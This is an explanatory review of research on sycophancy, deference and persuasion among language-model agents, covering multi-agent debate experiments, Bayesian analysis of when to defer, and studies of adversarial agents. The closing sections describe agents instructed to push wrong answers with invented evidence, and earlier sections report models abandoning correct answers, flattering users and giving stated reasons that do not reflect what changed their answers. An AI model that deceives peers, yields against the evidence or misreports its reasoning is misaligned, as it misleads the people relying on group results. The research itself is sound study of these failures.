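# Sycophancy and persuasion between AI agents: how language models give way to one another

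## What sycophancy, deference and persuasion mean between AI agents

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by reading messages and documents, calling software tools and acting on the results. Developers increasingly run such agents in groups. Two agents may negotiate a meeting time for two different people, or work on the same research problem and post their findings to a shared forum. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes test environments built around both situations.

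An agent's *peer* is another agent whose messages it reads and which has no formal authority over it. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Peers may share a principal, like the two researchers, or serve principals who want different things, like the two schedulers. An *overseer*, unlike a peer, can approve or refuse what another agent proposes.

A group of agents is worth running only if its members use what the others find. But their willingness to do so also lets a persuasive member spread a mistake or a lie. How much this willingness helps or harms depends on which messages influence an agent, and how strongly.

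### How a message changes an answer

A language model computes its answer from what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, and from its context, the text it is currently given. When a peer sends a message, the software that runs the group adds it to the agent's context, so it becomes part of the input for the agent's next answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) call the resulting change *in-context updating*. Models need this process to use a document, a search result or a correction, but through it a peer's error can also change their answers.

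Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took exam-style multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly on its own, then added one sentence supporting a wrong option and varied only the source of that sentence. Sources included the user, a friend, a professor and a textbook. Models moved toward the wrong answer whatever the source, and more often when the source looked reliable. When the sentence said the source was right 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, models adopted the wrong answer more often as the percentage rose. The output of a lookup tool was among the strongest influences, but a user's claim that a tool had returned the answer swayed most of the models nearly as much.

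The professor in this experiment was only a phrase in a prompt. Trusting a professor over a stranger makes sense, but an agent often has little more than such a phrase to judge a peer by. A peer can write "I ran the test and it failed" without having run anything, and an agent that can't rerun the test has no sure way to know.

Models also have trouble judging the argument itself. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents try to persuade one another on exam questions and matters of opinion. Meaningless padding, or a conclusion repeated several times, could persuade as well as coherent reasoning or better, which suggests that models are biased toward longer arguments. Adding a second model to check the arguments is only a partial safeguard. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), unsupported conclusions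 got past a judge model even when it could compare five agents' reports with the material they had read.

### Terms for the sender and the receiver

Suppose an agent has traced a program's crash to function A, and a peer replies that the fault lies in function B. If the peer offers an argument or points to a line in the log, that is *persuasion*, which Smith and colleagues define as supplying information, arguments or framings that the other agent takes into its reasoning, without lies or threats. Under this definition, a bad argument that works is still persuasion. Inventing the log line would be *deception*, because it gives the agent a false belief to act on. In *coercion*, the peer changes the agent's incentives by threatening to cut off a tool the agent needs, and may carry out the threat. Smith and colleagues leave open whether AI agents can experience harm, but an agent can be coerced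 if it depends on its tools and on finishing its task.

Persuasion and deception overlap when someone selects true statements to suggest a false conclusion, because this uses the means of persuasion to deceive. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* concerns this case, where agents infer a relationship that the evidence does not establish.

On the receiving side, *deference* means adopting another's judgment in place of one's own. The term is neutral, since deferring may be wise, for example if the peer wrote function B last week. *Conformity* means moving toward a position because many others hold it. Drawing on social psychology, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that excessive conformity, or alignment with a dominant agent, can lead a group to irrational or unjust outcomes.

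*Sycophancy* means agreeing with another party beyond what the evidence warrants, and *inter-agent sycophancy* is sycophancy directed at another agent instead of a user. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines inter-agent sycophancy in debates as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned role. A debater shows it by dropping a correct answer to match a peer's wrong one, and a judge by echoing a polished or confident answer that contains serious errors. The trouble with this definition is that it includes a motive, which nobody can observe in a transcript, and a model may give way for other reasons. An outsider can at least try to judge whether the evidence justified the agreement.

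The word "sycophancy" also covers several different behaviors. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measured it as agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's conduct in a personal quarrel, supporting the user's politics, or failing to question how a user frames a problem. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with flattery or moral validation. Factual sycophancy matters most between agents because they mostly exchange claims about what is true or what will work.

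### Sycophancy toward users and its suspected origin

Researchers first studied sycophancy in conversations between models and people. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer cut Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

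Sharma and colleagues attributed sycophancy to training on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a *preference model* learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the assistant toward responses that score well. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the assistant learns to agree with them. In an analysis of 15,000 such comparisons, matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people chose, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. The researchers also noted that sycophancy was already present when the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 began, which complicates this explanation.

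The explanation gained support in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the company's specification. OpenAI blamed how it had weighted feedback signals, according to *SpecEval* (2025).

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that human approval is a smaller cause of sycophancy than it seemed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three small open models, testing the copies released after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the larger increases came during a later stage that rewards checkable answers and involves no human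 approval, when the OLMo 3 model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the agreement that people preferred in human comparisons was appropriate. In three datasets the preferred response was more agreeable than its rival by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, and the gap was often widest where the user was right. There were exceptions, such as mistaken moral claims, where voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points. The paper also found that placing a matching user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, with no further training. This evidence suggests that human approval may contribute to sycophancy but is unlikely to be the main source.

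The origin of sycophancy matters for groups of agents because if models gave way only to please people, they would have little such reason to give way to each other. Shapira and colleagues tested this idea by telling models either that the user would see their answers or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim changed the answers about as much in both conditions, and separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would read them.

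The researchers then took two small open models and set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy toward users. Sycophancy fell and general ability barely changed, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples recovered 70–85% of them. So yielding to a user and accepting correction from a reliable source seem to share some mechanisms, though far from all.

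Models still give some extra weight to a user's opinion, and how much depends on the model. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured how far a third party's opinion and a user's opinion each shift a model's stated probability, in log-odds. A third party's opinion shifted GPT-4o-mini by 0.32, and a user's by only 0.08 more. For the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, a third party's opinion had almost no effect, and the user added 1.16. A model's score on a benchmark of sycophancy toward users is therefore a poor guide to how readily it will defer to a peer.

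### When an agent should give way

A peer's opinion is evidence, and an agent that ignored it would often be wrong. Bayes' rule gives how much the agent should change its confidence, based on its confidence before the peer's message and the probability of that message under each possible answer.

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. The agent is 70% sure of A. A peer that is right 80% of the time says B. If A is true, the peer says B by mistake with probability 0.2; if B is true, it says B with probability 0.8. In the form of the rule that Atwell and colleagues use:

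P(A, given that the peer says B) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

Confidence in A falls from 70% to about 37%, so the agent should switch. With two options and one honest peer, an agent should follow the peer if the peer's accuracy exceeds its own confidence.

Now a second peer also says B. If it worked out the answer separately and is equally accurate, confidence in A drops to about 13%. If it only copied the first peer, its message adds no evidence, and confidence in A stays at 37%. An agent that mistakes the copy for a separate opinion ends up far too sure of B. Conformity goes wrong in this way because a majority is strong evidence only to the extent that its members reached their views separately.

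Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the first peer is dishonest and pushes B whichever answer is true. The probability that it says B rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 when A is true, and to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 when B is true. The agent's confidence in A now falls only to about 54%, so it should keep its answer. Any chance of dishonesty above 20% is enough to make keeping A the right decision.

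| What the agent reads | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true | Confidence in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest peer says B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 37% |
| Two separate honest peers say B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 13% |
| One honest peer says B, a second copies it | 0.20 | 0.80 | 37% |
| One peer says B, with a 30% chance that it would do so regardless | 0.44 | 0.86 | 54% |

The arithmetic assumes that the agent's 70% is accurate and that the peer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's own. The second assumption is likely to be false for two copies of the same model, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. In practice, an agent rarely knows how accurate, independent or honest a peer is. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat Bayes' rule as a standard for judging an update and do not claim that models follow it.

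Atwell and colleagues asked each model for its own starting probability and estimates of the evidence, computed the conclusion these implied, and compared it with the conclusion the model gave. The typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. When a model reacted too weakly to evidence, sycophancy sometimes reduced the error, because the user's pressure pushed it in the direction it should have moved anyway.

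### Helpful and harmful flips

We learn little from counting changed answers, because yielding can be right. A *harmful flip* is a change from a correct to an incorrect answer after reading peers' responses, and a *helpful flip* is the reverse. Researchers studying sycophancy toward users make the same distinction. Yang and colleagues measure "regressive" sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. They exclude the "progressive" kind, where yielding corrects a mistake, because it is not clearly an error.

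The worked example shows how helpful and harmful flips trade off. The honest peer says B on 38 of 100 such questions. An agent that switches every time makes 24 helpful flips and 14 harmful ones, which raises its correct answers from 70 to 80. With the peer that may be dishonest, the same policy produces about 26 helpful flips and 31 harmful ones. An agent that never switches avoids every harmful flip but also loses every helpful one, so a good group member has to make the helpful flips without the harmful ones.

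*Susceptibility*, the distance an agent's answer moves after it reads a dissenting peer, does not by itself show whether the agent was right to move. In the experiments of Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. The lower rate is not necessarily better, because on half of the questions the model had first answered wrongly and the suggestion was correct. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 accepted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 hardly distinguished a reliable source from a bare assertion, while Sonnet 5 accepted most suggestions from either. Instructing the models to resist the user did not fix this, because they then accepted fewer suggestions from reliable sources as well.

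A model's susceptibility can change with the setting. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's sycophancy varies with the number of turns, the kind of feedback and the chances it gets to reconsider. Susceptibility is also separate from the ability to persuade. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), one model was both highly persuasive and the most easily swayed.

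Flips are an awkward measure because they depend on how things turned out. Shapira and colleagues instead judge an update by the support available when the model made it, since a credible source can be wrong and a baseless claim can happen to be true. In the worked example, the agent that correctly follows the honest peer still makes 14 harmful flips in every 100 questions, so a single harmful flip doesn't prove sycophancy. Better evidence is the balance of harmful and helpful flips over many questions, and whether the agent moves further for good reasons than for bad ones.

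## Honest agents in debate: when agreement replaces correct answers

In *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Researchers usually use exam questions with known answers, so they can tell when an agent abandons a correct answer and when it fixes a wrong one. In the experiments below, no agent was told to mislead the others, unlike in studies with adversarial debaters.

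### How a debate runs

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, used a typical version of debate, based on a design that Yilun Du and colleagues proposed in 2023. In the first round, each agent answers alone and explains its reasoning. In the next, the software gives each agent the question again, along with its own and the other agents' previous responses, and asks for an updated answer. Later rounds repeat this step with the newest responses. After the last round, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

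Part of any benefit from debate comes from the vote. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority vote will be right 78% of the time without any discussion. Copies of one model gain less because they make similar mistakes. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one copy of GPT-4o-mini scored 74.8% and a vote among three copies scored 75.6%.

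If only one agent in three has the right answer, a vote discards it, but in a debate the other two might recognise a sound argument or find their own mistake. A debate takes more computation than a vote on the agents' first answers, so it is only worth running if it is more accurate.

### Debates that lowered accuracy

Wynn and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They formed ten groups of three agents, some using one model and some a mix. Each group answered 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, 100 from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and 100 from GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They averaged the results over five repetitions.

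Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons. All ten groups did worse on CommonsenseQA, but only four did on GSM8K. The largest loss came on MMLU, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. A group with one copy of each model gained 5.6 points on the same test. Many of the other differences are no larger than the margin of error, and accuracy for three copies of GPT-4o-mini never changed by more than 0.8 points.

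Overall, agents switched from correct to wrong answers more often than from wrong to correct ones, and most agents that started with a wrong answer still had one at the end. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it. Agents that had kept a correct answer in the first round of debate were less likely to keep it in the second. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar weakness in three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, that judged solutions to problems. When the copies disagreed at the start, the correct one abandoned its answer in 35–40% of cases.

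Wynn and colleagues suspected sycophancy and tried a remedy from political science, where survey respondents give less partisan answers to factual questions when paid for being right. The team told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that it should maximise its total payoff. Harmful flips did not fall significantly, and in many cases they increased. The researchers concluded that sycophancy alone could not explain the failures.

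Comparing the numbers of harmful and helpful flips can mislead, because a group that starts with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones has nine times as many chances to make a harmful flip. Both counts may also include changes that peers didn't cause, since a model may change its answer simply because someone asks again.

### How many changes come from peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these causes. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The copies disagreed on 1,040 of the questions, which gave the researchers 5,200 first answers to study. For each first answer, they collected three separate second answers, one in each condition. The copy reconsidered without seeing the other four copies' responses, after seeing their answers, or after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

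With no peers, the agents changed 1,923 of the 5,200 answers, or 37%. Of the other 3,277 answers, 960 changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw only what its peers had chosen. Another 487 changed to a peer's answer only when the agent also saw the peers' reasoning. The remaining 1,830 either never changed or fit none of these patterns.

| What it took to change the answer | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | One wrong answer to another | Total |
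|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 | 1,923 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 | 960 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning as well | 166 | 146 | 175 | 487 |

When agents reconsidered their answers without seeing their peers' responses, they made 275 more helpful changes than harmful ones. Seeing peers' answers without the reasoning added a net 54 helpful changes. Among the changes that occurred only when agents saw peers' reasoning, harmful ones outnumbered helpful ones by 20. More than half of the answers that changed after an agent saw its peers' choices also changed when it saw nothing from them. Without the no-peer condition, the researchers would have wrongly attributed these changes to peers.

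The agents showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In about half of the cases where an agent was wrong and had kept its answer when alone, no peer had the right answer either. Hao and colleagues therefore looked at cases where a correct peer was available, and adjusted for how many peers supported the agent's own answer. Agents that saw only answers then moved from wrong to right 33% of the time and from right to wrong 24%.

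Even so, debate with peers made the group no more accurate than reconsideration alone. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 76.2% of the time on the first answers and 77.35% of the time after either reconsideration alone or debate with full reasoning. Compared with reconsideration, debate corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

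*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a mathematical explanation for why gains and losses might cancel. It treats an agent's chance of being right as a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected value in the next round equals its present value. In this model, a single debate may make an agent more or less accurate, but debate doesn't change accuracy on average. Tests with Qwen2.5-7B fit this fairly well on medical questions, where the agents' mean accuracy stayed at about 80% through five rounds. On formal logic, it fell from 49% to 40%, which is worse than the theory predicts.

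### Making agents more or less agreeable

If agents give way because they are too agreeable, changing how agreeable they are should change the results. Yao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. They measured inter-agent sycophancy and its effects in three ways:

- The *disagreement collapse rate* covers debates that begin with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right. It is the share of these that fail to end with every agent right or, if there is a judge, with a correct verdict.
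- The *negative agreement rate* is how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement.
- The *sycophancy score* runs from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-5-mini, reads the transcript and rates how far the agent echoed others without reasoning independently.

In decentralised debate, no agent presides over the others. Two Llama agents scored 83.7% on CommonsenseQA, against 85.0% for one alone, and their disagreement collapse rate was 86%. Larger groups did better. Three Qwen agents scored 72.1% on MMLU-Pro, against 66.5% for one. The gain may be partly due to voting, since it takes at least three agents for a majority to outvote a dissenter.

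In centralised debate, a judge reads the arguments and picks one agent's answer. Adding a judge raised the score of two Qwens from 66.6% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro. The judge in these tests was always Qwen, the stronger model, so the results overstate Llama's performance. Two Llamas with a Qwen judge scored 65.6%, slightly less than Qwen working alone.

Debaters with higher sycophancy scores abandoned correct answers more often (a correlation of 0.90), and judges with higher scores gave more wrong verdicts (0.64). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because of how sycophancy was scored. GPT-5-mini's instructions described it as changing a response to match others without independent reasoning, so an agent that often switched to a peer's answer would tend to get a high score whatever its reason for switching.

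Yao and colleagues then set each agent's agreeableness with one of eight instructions. These range from level 1, where a "troublemaker" is told to put accuracy first even if it must disagree, to level 8, where a "peacemaker" is told mainly to please the other agents, even at the expense of the facts. The researchers tried every combination of levels for the debaters, including no instruction.

Changing the debaters' agreeableness had modest effects on accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the accuracy of two Qwens ranged from 82.0%, when both were peacemakers, to 83.9%. For a Qwen and a Llama, it ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% and was highest when both were troublemakers. The widest range was 5.9 points, for a Qwen and a Llama on MMLU-Pro. Changing the judge's agreeableness made little difference. One likely reason for the narrow ranges is that copies of a model agree on many questions from the start,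 so their agreeableness can't affect those answers.

Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, so that some agents defend their answers while others stay open to correction. They also advise giving the judge a fixed, moderate level of sycophancy and stopping after two or three rounds, because sycophancy scores rose as debates went on. Their results support avoiding groups made up only of peacemakers, but the evidence for a mixture is weaker. The researchers picked the best of 45 or 81 combinations, and the differences were so small that the top result may have been due to chance.

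### Debate against working alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with *self-correction*, in which an agent revises its answer without seeing its peers' answers. Each team consisted of ten copies of one small model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 8B). Over three rounds, the teams answered mathematics problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and questions from five difficult subjects, such as college physics (MMLU-Hard).

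In debate, each of the ten agents read the reasoning of the other nine before revising its answer. In self-correction, each agent received a similar request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. A third condition gave each agent reasoning about entirely different problems, to test whether extra text alone could change the results. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this text "noise", but it is coherent and may contain useful calculation methods. In all three conditions, the team's answer came from a vote.

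| Test and model | One agent, one attempt | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

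Debate scored below self-correction in all six comparisons, though the differences for Llama may be due to chance. It also used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction. Debate usually scored higher than a single attempt, and on GSM-Hard it more than doubled Qwen's score. But self-correction did slightly better there, so Qwen's improvement came from revising and voting.

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways debate can fail. The first is *sycophantic conformity*, in which agents uncritically adopt the most common answer. Qwen agents on MMLU-Hard adopted the most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time, although their instructions warned that peers might be wrong. The rate was still 77% when agents read two peers instead of nine. However, this measure counts correct answers as well as wrong ones, and 87% of the agents in an average Qwen team already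 gave the same answer before reading anyone else's. There is stronger evidence in the comparison with self-correction, where debate raised agreement within the team from 81.7% to 90.1% but lowered accuracy by six points.

In *contextual fragility*, added text disrupts sound reasoning. After reading their peers' reasoning, Ministral agents on GSM-Hard abandoned correct answers 70% of the time, but agreement within the team was only 42%, compared with 55% in self-correction. Sycophancy is a poor explanation for this, because agents that gave way to one another should have agreed more. Adding unrelated reasoning cut Ministral's accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%, and adding peers' reasoning about the actual problem cut it to 20.7%.

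Added text can also lower scores by causing responses to be cut off. When Bertalanič and Fortuna first limited responses to 350 tokens, 82% of Ministral's final responses in MMLU-Hard debates were unusable, mostly because they reached the limit before stating an answer. Debate scored 40.7%, compared with 67.0% for self-correction. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank from 26 points to about 3.

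The last route is *consensus collapse*, where at least one agent has the right answer but it loses the vote. At least one Ministral agent was right at the end of debate on 53.0% of GSM-Hard problems, but the team was right on only 20.7%. This gap doesn't show that debate caused the loss, because such gaps also appear when agents don't discuss their answers. For Qwen and Llama on GSM-Hard, the gap was wider under self-correction (9.3 and 13.7 points) than under debate (5.7 and 9.3). There is better evidence that debate made Ministral teams lose correct answers. In 56 of the 100 cases where self-correction succeeded and debate failed, most of the team had been right before the debate began.

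All of these models are small and far weaker than the best available in late 2026. But using larger models may not solve the problem. In a preliminary test, the larger Qwen2.5-32B adopted the most common answer 95.4% of the time.

### Sycophancy, persuasion or disturbance?

The payoff prompt told agents that only correctness mattered, and it didn't help. This seems to be only weak evidence against sycophancy. The prompt should have helped if agents were giving up correct answers in order to agree, but they received no actual reward, and their ordinary instructions already asked for a correct answer. The result also fits persuasion, because an agent that mistakes a bad argument for a good one will follow it even if its only goal is to be right.

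Cau and Pansanella (2025) argue more directly for persuasion in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, published in *EPJ Data Science*. They simulated discussions of the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after its crew has replaced every part. They chose it because it has no scientifically correct answer. The 140 agents all ran on the same model, either Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, and each started with an assigned opinion on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement with a statement about the ship. In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion, and the other could move its own opinion one step.

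The populations converged, mostly on agreement with the statement. An early version of the study, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, listed sycophancy as one of the agents' two main characteristics. In a revised manuscript, Cau and colleagues tested that claim and rejected it. Agents that simply gave way would accept every opinion at a similar rate, but Mistral agents accepted over 60% of opinions more favourable to the statement than their own and as few as 20% of those less favourable. Llama agents showed the same pattern more weakly. The published paper calls this an asymmetric persuasion process.

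This is good evidence that Mistral agents did not defer to every peer, but they may have been too ready to agree with the statement itself. The Mistral populations came to agree both when it said that the ship was still the same and when it said that the ship was completely different. The Llama populations were less consistent and ended up mildly disagreeing with the second statement. Because the puzzle has no correct answer, the experiment can't show whether agents would abandon a right answer for a wrong one.

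Agents may also drift back to a view that their model already favours. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, pairs of agents typically converged on a particular opinion for each topic, usually after one exchange, and the agents that started furthest from it moved the most. Even before the discussion began, some models failed to hold their assigned opinion. This drift can look like deference to a peer even when the peer did little to cause it.

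Transcripts are of limited help in choosing between these explanations. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) forced agents to answer just after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that changed their answers in debate, 65% already gave their new answer at this point, compared with 22% of those that changed while reconsidering alone. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 49% and 13% for Gemma 4 E4B. In many cases, then, the written reasoning seems to elaborate a choice the model has already made. The model may still have weighed its peers' arguments while reading them, but its stated reasons are not a reliable record of what changed its answer.

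This weakens evidence that relies on agents' own explanations. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, for example, Qwen-VL cited Grok 4.20's reasoning 324 times to explain why it changed a verdict. Grok was among the least accurate of the three models and revised only 1.3% of its own verdicts. The counts suggest that a model's influence need not match its accuracy, but they can't show whether Grok's arguments caused the changes.

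*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) avoids this difficulty by changing what the agents see. Each model on a panel of judges gave a verdict, then read the verdicts of six peers. Leaving out ties, 260 of 270 changes went toward the peers' majority. But most of the change also occurred when judges reconsidered without seeing their peers' verdicts, so the peers mainly determined its direction. Models changed between 0.7% and 26.1% of their verdicts. When the researchers replaced the peers' opinions with random ones, the ranking of models by how often they changed their verdicts stayed almost exactly the same. How readily a model changes its verdict therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the merits of what its peers write.

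The answer to the dispute depends partly on how sycophancy is defined. If it means agreeing more than the evidence warrants, the Qwen teams that became more unanimous and less accurate are a plausible case. If it requires putting harmony first, as Yao and colleagues define it, none of these experiments can establish it. Ministral's failures on GSM-Hard look more like the result of added text disrupting the model, and the behavior of the Ship of Theseus populations fits selective persuasion or a pull toward the model's own view.

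Agreement after a debate is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears. Batra and colleagues found that debate beat a vote on the agents' first answers by only about one percentage point in two models, and by less in the third. Unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than when agents reconsidered alone. In longer debates, the agents' errors became so similar that three agents provided roughly as much evidence as one independent opinion.

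## Dishonest agents in a debate or advisory group

An *adversarial agent* is one that someone has instructed or altered to push the group toward a chosen wrong or harmful outcome. It won't drop a wrong answer when a peer shows why it is wrong, as an honest agent might. In the studies below, adversarial agents influence the others only through ordinary messages and, in some designs, a vote. They can't rewrite another agent's instructions or tamper with its tools. They can usually invent evidence, so they deceive as well as persuade.

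### One adversary among three debaters

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of a dishonest agent in a debate. In each debate, three copies of one model answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. The researchers gave one copy a wrong answer, told it to persuade the others and reminded it every round to keep its position. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), medical entrance exams and a set of US Supreme Court cases.

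The adversary typically lowered the group's accuracy by between 10% and almost 40% compared with a debate among three honest agents. Persuasion needn't explain all of this, because the adversary also casts one of the three votes. In the earlier voting example, three honest agents were each right 70% of the time and their majority was right 78% of the time. If an agent that always votes for a wrong answer replaces one of them, the majority is right only when both remaining agents are, which happens 49% of the time. That is a drop of 29 percentage points without any persuasion.

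Amayuelas and colleagues also had a better measure of influence, which compared the group's first vote with its last, both of which include the adversary. They also tracked *agreement with the adversary*, the share of the other agents that give its answer. If the adversary is persuasive, accuracy should fall between the two votes and agreement should rise. The table gives the range of both changes across the four tests, in percentage points.

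| Model | Change in the group's accuracy | Change in agreement with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −20 to −30 | +28 to +40 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12 to −25 | +33 to +43 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9 to −23 | +18 to +30 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −9 to −17 | +10 to +23 |
| GPT-4o | −6 to +9 | −10 to −5 |

GPT-4o was the exception: its honest agents moved away from the adversary on all four tests.

The researchers concluded that persuasiveness is the key to a successful attack, but these results can't establish that because the same model played both the adversary and the honest agents. GPT-3.5 may have been persuasive, easy to persuade, or both. In a more direct test, the adversary drafted several arguments on TruthfulQA questions and another model picked the most convincing one. With GPT-3.5, the group's loss of accuracy grew from 25.6 to 32.4 points, yet the rise in agreement with the adversary shrank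 from 40.1 to 30.0 points. With GPT-4o, a 2.6-point gain in accuracy became a 5.0-point loss, although the honest agents still moved away from the adversary. More convincing arguments seem to reduce accuracy somewhat further, but the evidence is mixed.

Extending the debate to as many as nine rounds didn't help, because agents that had adopted the wrong answer didn't return to the right one. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall, as expected when a single liar has a smaller share of the votes, but they still lost accuracy from round to round. Warning the honest agents about a possible adversary helped only some models.

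*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026) reaches almost the same conclusions. A single adversary lowered accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents, adding rounds or giving simple warnings did not reliably prevent this. Part of the lost accuracy could again come from the adversary's own vote. Kraidia and colleagues also report that letting an adversary look up documents can make a flawed argument seem more credible, even when the documents are poor. In the 2024 study, by contrast, background reading made GPT-3.5 a slightly less effective adversary.

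### What the group loses with an honest agent

Even after allowing for the vote, it is easy to overestimate how persuasive the adversary's lies are. The adversary replaced an honest agent that might have corrected the others. Without that agent, the others would do worse even if the adversary persuaded nobody.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured this loss by running three versions of the same group for five rounds. The first had three honest copies of one model. In the second, an honest newcomer running on a different model replaced one of the copies. In the third, that newcomer was adversarial. The researchers altered the correct answer in advance to produce a plausible wrong one, which the adversary committed to and defended briefly, within the same length limit as the other agents.

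The table shows how often the original model's honest copies were right at the end. "Help forgone" is how many percentage points an honest newcomer would have added to the original group's accuracy, and "harm added" is how many the adversary took away from it.

| Honest agents and test | Original group | Honest newcomer | Adversarial newcomer | Help forgone | Harm added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
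| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% | 29.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, school mathematics | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% | 3.6 | 6.9 |

Nilayam and colleagues define the *replacement cost* as the difference in accuracy between a group joined by an honest agent and one joined by an adversarial agent. For the Llama 70B agents, it was 49.3 points. More than half of that came from losing the help an honest agent would have given, although comparing only those two groups might suggest that persuasion caused all of it. For GPT-4.1, nearly all of the difference came from losing that help, and the adversarial agent itself barely changed the final score.

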